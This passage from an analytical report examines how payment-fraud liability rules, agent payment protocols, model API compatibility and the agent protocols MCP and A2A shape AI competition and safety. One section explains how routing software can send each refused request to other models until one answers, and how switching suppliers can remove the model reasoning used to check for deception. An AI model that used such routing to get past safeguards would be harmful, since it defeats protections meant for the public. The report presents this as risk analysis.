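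These figures do not prove that chips failed. They come from large banks' debit cards, and Hayashi had to estimate how those banks' payments divided between stores and remote sales. Without chips, skimming might have pushed fraud higher. In-person credit card fraud also fell early on, from $2.38 billion in 2015 to $1.99 billion in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*. But an 80 percent reduction at selected merchants greatly overstates what the chip achieved for American debit cards as a whole.

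### The United Kingdom and the importance of PINs

The United Kingdom began moving to chip cards in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006, five years before an American network announced its plan to switch. Governments in many countries encouraged or ordered the change, while in the United States the industry organized it. In many of these countries, customers also entered a PIN, which makes a lost or stolen card much harder to use. Hayashi reports that fraud involving counterfeit cards and fraud involving lost or stolen cards have both declined in many countries since they adopted chips.

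American credit card networks and Visa-type debit networks required only a signature, then dropped that requirement in 2018. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person debit fraud in 2015 was 3.2 cents per $100 when customers entered a PIN and 10.8 cents when they did not. Requiring a PIN might have prevented some of that fraud, but merchants that asked for PINs may have differed in other ways that explain part of the gap.

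Fraud losses still differ between countries. In 2023, in-person fraud cost 14.2 cents per $100 on Visa-type debit networks in the United States and 5.1 cents on the PIN networks. It cost 1.0 cent on cards in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area. A liability rule can lead merchants to install a safeguard, but the benefit depends on how good the safeguard is and whether criminals can avoid it.

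### Fraud moves online

A card's chip does nothing when a customer types the card number into a website. Merchants generally remained liable for fraud on these remote purchases after the shift. In the first year after the deadline, American in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, but remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total fraud increased. A Federal Reserve presentation (2018) shows that the use of stolen account numbers overtook counterfeit cards in 2016 as the most costly type of fraud.

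Some of this increase would have happened anyway because people were buying more online, but remote fraud also rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100 of remote spending, so growth in sales cannot explain all of it. Hayashi and colleagues note that online fraud had increased in many other countries after they adopted chips. The timing suggests that some criminals changed methods, but the data do not show how many. By 2023, remote payments accounted for 54.3 percent of American debit card fraud and counterfeit cards for 17.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*.

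### Data security rules

Card networks protect stored card numbers differently, through the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It requires them to limit who can see the data, encrypt card numbers sent over public networks and test their systems regularly. Merchants' banks enforce these requirements by contract. Many small merchants assess their own compliance, while the largest usually need a more formal assessment.

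A bank can tell from a payment record whether the terminal read the chip, but not whether the merchant's employees share passwords or an old database still contains card numbers. A merchant can also pass its annual assessment and become less secure the next day.

Fraud figures are a poor measure of compliance. The Federal Reserve does not count a data breach as payment fraud until someone uses the stolen information, which may happen much later and at a different merchant. Criminals still had plenty of card data in 2016, when $3.46 billion was lost through stolen account numbers, but we cannot tell from that figure which businesses lost the data or whether they were following the rules.

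### Complaints about costs and market power

In 2011, issuing banks bore 59.8 percent of debit card fraud losses and merchants 38.3 percent. By 2023, the banks' share had fallen to 28.3 percent and the merchants' had risen to 49.9 percent. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* argues that merchants pay twice for fraud, because interchange fees already include money for banks' fraud losses.

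Data on fraud losses give this complaint some support. In 2023 fraud cost 17.6 cents per $100 of debit spending, of which merchants lost about 8.8 cents, banks 5.0 cents and cardholders 3.8 cents. Federal rules let large banks charge an interchange fee of up to 21 cents plus 5 cents per $100. According to the coalition, the 5 cents per $100 is meant to cover the average bank's fraud losses, and it roughly equals what banks lost in 2023.

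Banks still have a reason to prevent fraud, because the fee a bank collects does not depend on its own losses. A bank that reduces its losses to 3 cents per $100 can still collect 5 cents. The Federal Reserve also attributes much of the increase in merchants' share of losses to the growth of online shopping, where merchants already bore most of the losses. Merchants' share of online losses fell slightly after 2011. The 2015 rule contributed to the increase in merchants' overall share but was not its only cause.

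Cardholders' share rose from less than 2 percent to 21.8 percent, which is harder to defend. By 2023 they bore more of the loss from counterfeit debit cards than either banks or merchants did, although they could not install terminals or choose the security features on their cards. Hayashi suggests that cardholders may have become slower to report fraud or that banks may have tightened their refund conditions, but has not established the cause.

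Some merchants also paid for fraud because of a delay they could not control. They had to get new terminals certified before using the chip, and some small and medium-sized merchants were still waiting when the deadline came. They were liable for counterfeit payments until the terminals were certified. In 2016, months after the deadline, Visa stopped banks from charging back counterfeit payments under $25 and limited chargebacks to ten for each account.

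Visa and Mastercard could also have used the chip to weaken competitors. They owned rights to the technology, and federal rules required every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks. Hayashi and colleagues explain that the two companies could have met this requirement by sharing their chip technology only with each other or with chosen PIN networks. In February 2014, after a long dispute, Visa and Mastercard began agreeing to license the necessary software identifier to domestic rivals for free. The two-network rule gave those rivals some protection from a security standard that others controlled.

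Merchants have less protection from rising network fees. The average fee that banks and merchants pay the networks rose from 9.8 cents per debit payment in 2011 to 12.9 cents in 2023. The fee barely changed as a share of the average payment, which weakens the claim that fees have outpaced sales. But merchants and their banks paid 64.9 percent of those fees in 2023, up from 44.3 percent in 2009. The liability shift worked partly because few merchants could afford to refuse the major cards, and the same dependence makes it hard for them to resist fees and rules they consider unfair.

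### Payments by AI agents

Existing card rules are designed for purchases that a person chooses. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, may choose a product and pay for it while the customer is asleep. The merchant then needs to know whether the agent is genuine, whether the customer agreed to the purchase and who will pay if something goes wrong.

Google's protocol for agent payments, AP2, concentrates on proof of consent. It works alongside general protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, because a language model can make mistakes. If a customer wants size 9 running shoes for less than $100, the purchase can proceed as follows:

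1. The agent drafts the conditions. A screen controlled by ordinary software, without a language model, shows them to the customer, who signs them.
2. The agent finds a pair for $90, and the merchant signs a description of the order.
3. The agent signs the purchase with its own digital key, which the customer's signed conditions identify.
4. The merchant checks that the order meets the conditions for the goods. The payment network and the service that supplies the card details check the conditions for the payment.
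5. Each side issues a signed receipt that can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Ordinary software does the checks in the fourth step, so a price of $110 would fail however persuasively the agent described the shoes. But if the customer forgot to specify a color, a pair in the wrong color would pass, because the record contains only what the customer approved. AP2 also allows an approved agent provider to vouch for the customer's consent in place of the customer's own digital signature. The proof of consent is then only as reliable as the provider, much as signed caller ID depends on carriers that grade their own calls.

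The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, limits what the agent can spend. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), Stripe gives the application a token that replaces the card number and works only for the authorized payment. The agent's platform never receives the real card details. The merchant remains the official seller and handles delivery, so the customer knows whom to contact about a missing or faulty product.

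Mastercard and Visa also replace the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* describes permissions and spending limits that the cardholder sets. Mastercard's separate Verifiable Intent system records what the customer authorized, and the company has made the specification public, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, helps merchants distinguish approved agents from other bots on their websites.

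### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

The new standards are better at recording a purchase than at determining who bears the loss from fraud. The AP2 specification does not cover how to resolve disputes. Its designers aim to supply evidence that payment networks can use when they set their own liability rules.

Card rules already cover many cases of fraud. Worldpay, a payment processor, says the issuing bank generally bears the risk of fraud if an agent has identified itself properly and uses a valid token. Worldpay finds no clear answer on who bears the loss when a genuine agent misunderstands or exceeds an instruction. The Green Sheet's *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute* describes another difficult case, in which the merchant and the agent both acted correctly but the customer did not want the purchase.

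The networks differ in how they treat these mistakes:

- **Visa** released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. An account by TinyFish quotes a rule that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction."
- **Mastercard** did not say who would ultimately pay if an agent exceeded its instructions. When Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, asked about this, the company pointed to the record that Verifiable Intent would provide.
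- **American Express** plans to cover mistakes by registered agents that send it proof of what the customer wanted. When it announced the protection in April 2026, it had not finished its specification for registering agents, as American Express' *The next generation of commerce* shows.

American Express can make such a promise more easily because it runs the network and often issues the cards too. Visa would have to impose the cost on banks that issue its cards or on other members. The promise gives AI developers a reason to register their agents and keep proof of consent, just as the 2015 rule gave merchants a reason to install terminals. But if American Express pays for mistakes and cannot recover the money from the developer, the developer has less reason to prevent those mistakes.

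US law does not settle who pays for an AI agent's mistakes either. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that the law cannot hold the agent itself responsible, so a person or company has to pay. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Providers are best placed to correct an agent that often makes the same mistake, but they have less control over a customer who gives vague instructions or a merchant who describes a product incorrectly.

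### A race to set the standard

Agents still make few purchases on their own. In April, Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited. The Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* noted that cardholders were still approving each payment. In September, Mastercard launched an option that lets an agent buy without asking each time, while Visa was still introducing its own product. In a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7 percent of American and British fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions they had set. More than half were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them.

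Payment companies are moving ahead of this demand. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide told Sataua that they were engaged in "a land grab for infrastructure standards" and that the winners could keep the business for decades. This competition for the market gives each company a reason to launch early, even before it has decided who pays for mistakes. Mastercard's September launch fits that description, although Mastercard might have launched then even if Visa had waited.

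Compatibility could make an early lead less valuable. Visa says its Intelligent Commerce Connect, which was in a pilot in April 2026, lets merchants accept payments through several protocols, including the one from OpenAI and Stripe. If merchants can accept all the major protocols through one connection, an AI developer has less reason to rush its own protocol into use. Visa would still benefit from owning the shared connection.

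### Larger, rarer and less traceable harms

Liability works well for payment fraud partly because merchants can afford the losses. A store that neglects security may lose $900, and its bank can take the money from its account. An AI company could cause far more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million a year, because it can't lose more than it is worth. It would save money by not spending $200 million a year on a safeguard that removed the entire risk.

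Requiring insurance or a deposit could make the company bear more of the cost, but few insurers could cover a $1 trillion loss. In Gan's race model, a catastrophe also destroys the value of every lab, which would leave nobody in the industry able to pay.

The rules are difficult to set when harms are rare. American debit networks process about 100 billion payments a year, enough to compare losses on magnetic-stripe and chip payments within months. Even with so much data, Visa's and Hayashi's figures suggest different conclusions about how well the chip worked. If an AI accident happened once in ten years, a network would have little evidence about which safeguard could have prevented it.

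Chargebacks also depend on a record that names the merchant, the date and the amount. If someone used several AI models to plan an attack, investigators might never learn which model's help was decisive. The victims might have no contract with any of the developers, so a network's rules would give them no right to compensation.

The 2015 rule avoided some of the problem of tracing harm by basing liability on whether the merchant had a working chip terminal, which was much easier to establish than whether the merchant had caused the fraud. An agent network could similarly make a company pay for an unauthorized purchase or a deleted file if the company had failed to check the user's signed instructions. This could work for common, limited harms with a known safeguard, but developers have no equivalent of the chip for many of the most serious dangers of AI.

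For those dangers, payment afterward would come too late or be far too small, so a network would have to rely on tests that a developer must pass before its agent can connect. But a network that earns fees from its members may be reluctant to turn a large one away. Exclusion is also a strong threat only to a firm that needs the connection. Few stores can do without Visa, but an AI lab could release a dangerous model without joining a payment network.

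## Model APIs: one request format, many suppliers

A developer can sell access to an AI model without joining a network or agreeing on an interface with its competitors, and each large developer has designed its own API. But many suppliers accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, and software can translate between that format and the others. Sending a request to a different model is now easy, although moving a whole product still takes work.

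### What a request contains

As Ding (2026) explains in *LLM-Rosetta*, a request needs only the name of a model and a list of messages, but it usually contains more. For example, the software behind a travel company's chatbot sends standing instructions, such as to discuss only travel, along with the customer's question and the earlier messages in the conversation. It can also list tools the model may use, such as a flight search, and set a maximum length for the answer. If the model needs the flight search, it returns the tool's name and the cities and dates to look up. The software runs the search and sends the results in another request. Each reply can include a count of tokens, the short pieces of text by which suppliers usually charge.

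The large developers arrange this information differently. OpenAI's older format, Chat Completions, puts the standing instructions in the list of messages, while Anthropic's format has a separate field for them. Google's format splits each message into "parts." OpenAI's newer format, Responses, puts messages, tool requests and the model's reasoning as separate items in one list.

Ding compared these four formats, which come from three companies, and found a common core of nine content types that covers them all: text, images, audio, files, tool requests, tool results, reasoning, refusals and citations. Ding's software, also called LLM-Rosetta, translates each format into this core and back. Four formats need four translators this way, compared with six for translating directly between every pair. Ten formats would need 10 translators instead of 45.

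In Ding's tests, a request translated into the common core and back came out unchanged if the software kept supplier-specific details, which it drops by default. Each translation took less than 0.1 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the formats themselves are a small obstacle to switching suppliers, but it doesn't show that two models will respond to the same request in the same way.

### How OpenAI's format spread

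Chat Completions became an early standard because OpenAI was early, not because a committee chose it. Programmers had already written software for it, so a new supplier could reach them by accepting the same requests. A supplier that does this has built an adapter of the kind Katz and Shapiro described. Independent programmers have also built adapters, such as LiteLLM, which lets software written for OpenAI's format use more than 100 suppliers.

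*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely suppliers had adopted the format by testing 18 companies that host open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. An average of 12.2 companies supported each tested model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and 3.6 through an Anthropic-compatible one.

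The data come from late 2025 and from AI Ping, a routing service that passes customers' requests to different models or hosts. Several of the researchers work there. About 89 percent of the sampled requests came from within China, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The data also exclude closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Compatibility was also incomplete. Some hosts reported success when a request had failed, so a customer's software could mistake an empty reply for an answer.

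Most hosts charged within 5 percent of the official price for popular models, but their speeds varied widely. Li and colleagues calculated that sending about 1.5 million requests for one model to other hosts would have cost 37.8 percent less than using the official service. They did not establish that the answers would have been equally good. Competition between hosts gives them little reason to rush the development of new models, since they all sell one that already exists. But they could save money by leaving out safety filters.

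OpenAI has since tried to make its newer format a common one as well. It started a project called Open Responses in January 2026, according to LLM-Rosetta's documentation. It is meant to let programmers move between closed and open models without rewriting their code, as InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) reports. Open Responses' *Specification* defines common items, such as messages and tool requests, that several suppliers support. A supplier can add its own items if it labels them with its name (as in "openai:web_search_call"), but software that relies on these items will still need changes to work with other suppliers.

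Heise online's *Open Responses* lists Nvidia, the model library Hugging Face and the routing service OpenRouter among the launch partners, but not Anthropic or Google. IETF's *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026) also builds on OpenAI's newer format, but it is a draft proposal to the body that sets internet standards, not an adopted standard.

Katz and Shapiro would expect a dominant firm to resist compatibility, but OpenAI was no longer dominant among business customers. Its share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. With a shared format, OpenAI may now gain more customers than it loses. It also benefits if rivals have to follow its design, though the project's open license lets others copy and change the specification.

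### What still ties customers to a supplier

A company that switches models has to test the new one on its own tasks and often rewrite its prompts. Suppose this costs $20,000 and the new model cuts the company's bill by a quarter. A company that spends $100,000 a month recovers the cost in less than a month. One that spends $1,000 a month needs 80 months, but AI developers typically keep a model version in service for only about 16.

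Stored conversations also tie customers to a supplier. Open Responses lets a supplier keep the earlier messages on its own servers, so the customer sends only the new message and the ID of the last reply. Other suppliers can't use that ID. A customer can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the conversation and sending it each time. The customer has less control over the model's reasoning, which a supplier may return in encrypted form. The customer can send the encrypted text back to the same supplier to continue a task, but no other supplier can read it.

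Caching can also make it expensive to switch suppliers mid-task. A supplier that has just processed a long document can store the result and charge less for further questions about it, while a new supplier has to process the whole document again. Ding notes that programs which translate everything into OpenAI's format can lose Anthropic's caching controls.

Customers also have ties to suppliers that have little to do with message formats. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that customers usually buy a service, not just a model. Banks, hospitals and public agencies may need a contract that specifies where their data is kept and who is liable for mistakes. Many customers have also connected the model to their tools and databases, and agent protocols may make those connections easier to move.

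Even when customers are free to switch suppliers, a rival may be unable to serve them. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close in ability to the best American models. Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity.

### How much customers switch

Few companies replace their supplier outright. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites figures from other sources showing that 66 percent of enterprise teams upgraded in a year to a newer model from a supplier they already used, six times as many as changed supplier. Yet Anthropic's share of spending more than tripled in two years. A supplier can gain share without replacing another because companies often add a supplier and gradually send it more work. Such a company may never count as having switched, but its original supplier still loses business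 it might have had.

Individuals also use several suppliers. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chat products in late 2025. Of the 237 people in the main sample, 170 gave complete information about the products they used. Among those 170, 82.4 percent had used at least two in the past six months, and 52.9 percent at least three. The researchers recruited people mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and most respondents used AI every day, so the general public probably uses fewer products.

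The same survey suggests that early suppliers keep an advantage even when it is easy to try others. People whose first AI chat product was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who started with another product rated it 2.82. Habit may explain some of the gap, but people who tried another product first may also have had different needs.

Several studies use data from OpenRouter, where a customer can change models by editing one line. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined the use of 249 models there between January and April 2025, focusing on three releases. Customers adopted each new model quickly, and its use leveled off or grew more slowly after a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of rival companies' models did not obviously change. Two new Google models gained customers without a visible drop in the use of competing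 models.

Fradkin also found that four popular apps, two for programming and two for chat, each used a mix of models. This shows that apps multi-home, but not necessarily that people do, because each user may have stayed with a single model. Price and benchmark scores did not fully explain which models were popular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens instead of $1.25 and scored lower on a programming test.

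Customers on OpenRouter later sent a much larger share of their work to open models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80 percent of its tokens, according to research that Taboga cites. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) processed only 23 percent. These figures count different groups of models, so Taboga also compares the four labs with themselves:

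| Week beginning | Tokens processed by the four labs' closed models | Share of all OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The labs' share fell sharply in six months even though use of their models nearly tripled, so much of the change came from new work going to other models rather than existing work leaving. Counting tokens also exaggerates the importance of cheap models. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still applied, closed models with 23 percent of the tokens would earn about 71 percent of the revenue.

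Low prices alone don't seem to attract many customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. The study compared different models, and more expensive ones are often better, so this does not show what would happen if a developer cut the price of one model.

OpenRouter attracts software developers who want to be able to switch models. Programming and role-playing apps make up a large part of its traffic. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use products such as ChatGPT directly. The data are most useful for showing what happens when switching is unusually easy.

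### How long a lead lasts

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how fast models lose business. They treated each version of a model as a separate product and tracked its share of customer spending. The typical frontier version, defined as one in the top tenth for capability at release, lost half its share within 12 weeks of its first month. After a year it had lost about 96 percent.

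The models lost share because better ones appeared. They did not get worse, and their prices rarely changed. For each leading version that Zhang and colleagues examined, other companies released between 48 and 74 comparable or better models. About four-fifths of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year went to newer rival models, or about two-thirds under a different definition of the frontier. Between a tenth and a third went to the developer's own newer models.

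This can be true even though Fradkin found that rivals' use did not obviously fall after a release. Fradkin looked at the amount of use over three months, while Zhang and colleagues looked at shares of revenue over almost three years. In a market growing this fast, a model can keep its existing use and still lose share.

How quickly customers moved depended on the task. A frontier version's share of use halved in about 9 weeks for programming and 29 weeks for role-play, but did not fall for translation. New models typically entered an app's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, but the full adjustment took longer, with about half of it happening within five and a half weeks.

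A developer's lead lasts much longer than the lead of any one version:

| What declines | How quickly |
|---|---|
| A frontier version's share of revenue | Halves in about 12 weeks |
| The share of a developer that stops releasing new models | Would halve in about 4 months, according to the model |
| A developer's lead in capability after a strong release | Halves in about 12 to 17 months |
| The extra revenue a developer gains from that release | No measurable decline within a year |

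The last two rows matter most for the value of being early. A developer that pulls ahead can use the same data, methods and infrastructure to build its next model. Its customers could easily leave, but they stay because it again offers them something better. Compatibility does little to reduce this advantage. Zhang and colleagues detected no decline in the extra revenue, but they might have missed a slow one.

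The pressure to release also depends on how fast other developers move. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a version loses share in proportion to the progress of the alternatives. If all developers halved their pace, each version would keep its customers for about twice as long. A developer that slowed down alone would get no such benefit, so each developer has a reason to race.

Training costs add to the pressure. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at a 60 percent profit margin, a frontier version must be earning at a rate of $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch to cover the cost of its own training run. Developers can spread some of that cost over several versions, so one disappointing launch need not ruin them.

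The paper concludes that developers invest too little in improving their models, because customers receive benefits that developers can't charge for. Its calculation includes profits, customers' gains and the cost of computing power, but not the risk of accidents. If faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, the best pace could be much slower.

### What a late release costs

Easy switching can make a lead worth less but a delay more expensive, and an example shows how these effects combine.

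Suppose a lab sells $10 million of API access a week. A rival releases a better model, and the lab takes four weeks to release one as good. If the lab never caught up, half its business would eventually leave. The table compares three kinds of market.

| How customers behave | Most business lost at any time | Total lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| They leave immediately and return as soon as the lab catches up | 50% | $20 million |
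| They leave and return gradually, at roughly the speed Zhang and colleagues measured | 20% | $20 million |
| Most are locked in, but customers with 10% of sales choose a supplier during the delay and stay with the rival for a year | 10% | $52 million |

In the second market, 12 percent of the business that has yet to switch does so each week. Only a fifth of the business has left by the time the lab catches up, but those customers take longer to return. The lab loses about $5 million in sales before its release and $15 million afterward. Slower switching therefore delays the lost sales but doesn't reduce their total.

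The delay costs the lab most under lock-in because the few customers who leave stay away for a year. If they could leave the rival after ten weeks, the lab would lose only $10 million, less than in the other two markets. Easy switching also makes more customers willing to leave. If 80 percent of the business left immediately, instead of half, a four-week delay would cost $32 million.

Easy switching leads more customers to leave a lab that falls behind, but it reduces the benefit of racing if they return soon enough to outweigh the larger loss. The OpenRouter evidence gives only limited support for this. Customers change versions quickly, but developers seem to keep the revenue they gain from a strong release for at least a year. A lab that falls behind may therefore need a better model, not just an equal one, to recover its position.

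The evidence also suggests that compatibility makes labs compete less to lock customers in and more to keep winning them. This gives a lab less reason to rush any one launch, but a constant reason to keep releasing models.

Developers respond quickly to rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 appeared, and Google also introduced new models. These releases may have been planned in advance. Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve to release when a rival does, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. If labs do hold models back, a fast response need not mean that they shortened safety testing.

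A developer may care about much more than the sales it would lose next month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing to go public as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can speed up its own development. According to Mowshowitz, the filing also makes clear that Anthropic will not slow its research unless the rest of the industry does. Easier switching between APIs would do little to remove the fear of losing to rivals, since that fear concerns research inside the labs.

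### Whether customers reward safeguards

The evidence on this question is thin. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 170 people described the most frustrating limitation of AI chat products. The most common complaint was false or invented answers (38 responses), followed by "censorship" (26), which included refusals of reasonable requests. The researchers sorted the answers themselves without an independent check, so these counts are approximate.

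Content policy was also the most important reason for choosing Grok, xAI's chatbot, among the 26 Grok users who rated their reasons. The survey suggests that some people prefer a product with fewer restrictions. It does not show how many would accept a greater risk of serious harm to get one, since refusing to write a violent story is very different from refusing to help someone make a weapon.

According to Taboga, regulated organizations require audits, secure data handling and a supplier that accepts legal responsibility, among other things. A developer that meets these requirements may keep customers even if a rival's model is slightly better. But the requirements mainly protect the customer. A bank may insist that its data stay private without checking whether the same model could help someone else attack another company.

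The studies of switching cannot fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues' demand estimates include capability, price, speed and the length of text a model can handle, but not the quality of its safeguards. Fradkin's data do not distinguish customers who switched for a better answer from those who switched to avoid a refusal. Neither study compares releases delayed by safety testing with releases that were late for other reasons.

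Customers may not distinguish a delay for safety work from any other delay. A programmer who needs a better model this week can see that a rival offers one, but can't easily tell whether the slower lab used the time to make its model safer. Public test results could help if customers trusted them and cared about the harms the tests measured.

### Why a compatible replacement may be less safe

A shared format makes it easy to switch models, but the new model may lack the old one's safeguards. Suppose a company tests a health chatbot and finds that the model reliably refuses to recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. The company then switches to a cheaper model that accepts the same request format. The software still works, but the new model recommends the dose. The common core that Ding identified includes a way to label a refusal and explain the reason for it, but does not specify when a model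 should refuse.

The risk remains even if the model's name stays the same. Li and colleagues note that a host may compress a model, train it further, change its settings or add safety filters. Each change can affect how the model behaves. A customer could get inconsistent protection if a routing service sends one request to a host with filters and the next to a host without them.

Routing also makes it easier to get around one developer's refusals. OpenRouter lets customers name a second model to use if the first is unsuitable or unavailable. A customer could write similar software that sends every refused request to another model. Suppose three models independently refuse a particular dangerous request 99, 95 and 80 percent of the time. The first model alone would answer 1 percent of the time, but software that tried all three would get an answer about 25 percent of the time.

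The danger depends on whether the less restrictive model can give useful help. If it can, the strict developer loses a customer while the public gains little protection, so the developer has less reason to keep its safeguards. If only the most capable models can provide dangerous help, the few developers that make them can still protect the public by all refusing to provide it.

A customer that switches suppliers can also lose a way to check the model. Open Responses lets suppliers return the model's full reasoning, a summary, an encrypted version or none of it. A company that reads the full reasoning to look for signs of deception could no longer do so if its new supplier provided only a summary.

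Customers can add their own protections, such as a filter on the model's answers or a rule that a person must approve large payments. These can stay in place when the model changes, but customers still have to test whether they work with the new one. This testing is a switching cost. Customers who skip it can move to the latest model sooner and more cheaply, so some of the speed of switching may come at the expense of safety.

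## Agent protocols: MCP and A2A

An AI agent can move a meeting itself, rather than just explain how, if software connects it to the user's calendar. Two standards now provide many of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which came from Google, connects agents to one another. Both make it easier for customers to switch AI developers, but they also let a new model act on many systems as soon as it is released.

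### One tool call

MCP divides the work among three components. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The server gives access to a tool or a set of data, such as a company's file store. The client is a part of the host that exchanges messages with one server.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to delete three old drafts. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, describe the basic sequence, and a version of MCP from July 2026 adds a way to ask for confirmation:

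1. The client fetches the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs.
2. The host sends the employee's request to the model along with these descriptions.
3. The model replies with the name of the deletion tool and the names of the three files.
4. The client sends this to the server as a tool call.
5. The server replies that it needs confirmation. The host asks the employee whether to delete three files, and the client repeats the call with the answer.
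6. The server deletes the files and returns the result. The host passes the result to the model, which calls another tool or tells the employee that the job is done.

Model suppliers' shared request formats cover the second and third steps, where software exchanges messages with a model. MCP covers the exchange with the server, so one server can work with any model whose host supports MCP.

### From 1,000 connections to 205

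Before MCP, programmers usually wrote a separate adapter for each combination of model and tool, so connecting 5 models to 200 tools could require 1,000 adapters. With a common protocol, each model needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 205. Adding a sixth model then requires one more client instead of up to 200 more adapters.

This matters most to newcomers. If each adapter cost $5,000, connecting a new model to every tool would have cost $1 million. Tool developers would have started with the most popular model, which would have strengthened its lead. A common protocol weakens this indirect network effect, because a tool built for the leader's customers also works for the newcomer's.

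The actual saving is smaller because MCP specifies how to call a tool but not what the tool should do, so a company still has to test whether a new model uses its tools correctly. MCP versions also differ. Li, Song and colleagues count four in 13 months and cite data showing that more than half of publicly available clients supported only an older connection method.

A model also has limited room for tool descriptions. In tests with tools from Alibaba Cloud, where many of these researchers work, Gemini 3 Flash could hold 774 descriptions, but Claude Opus 4.5 could hold only 125, too few for the 200 tools in the example. Other software has to choose which tools the model sees, and a company that controls this choice could favor its own services.

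### What A2A adds

An MCP call gives a server exact inputs, while A2A lets one agent give another a task and let it work out the details. For example, a retailer's agent might ask a supplier's agent to replace a late shipment for no more than $5,000. The supplier's agent could check its stock, propose another date and ask a question before accepting. The retailer doesn't need to know which model or tools the supplier uses.

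A2A agents find each other through "agent cards," which describe what an agent can do and how to contact it. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), programmers previously had to write custom code for each new pairing of agents built on different frameworks. Connecting 20 such agents to one another would mean writing code for 190 pairs, but with A2A each agent needs only one interface.

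### Who controls the protocols

Anthropic launched MCP with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, according to MCPowered's *Anthropic MCP*, an unofficial history. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it, according to Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The payments company Block contributed its goose agent, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. A2A joined in August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* also lists Open Responses, a model request format that OpenAI started. The foundation therefore now hosts standards from three competing AI developers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members by October 22, 2026.

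The protocols have spread quickly. MCP's main software kits had nearly half a billion monthly downloads by July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. More than 150 organizations back A2A, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services.

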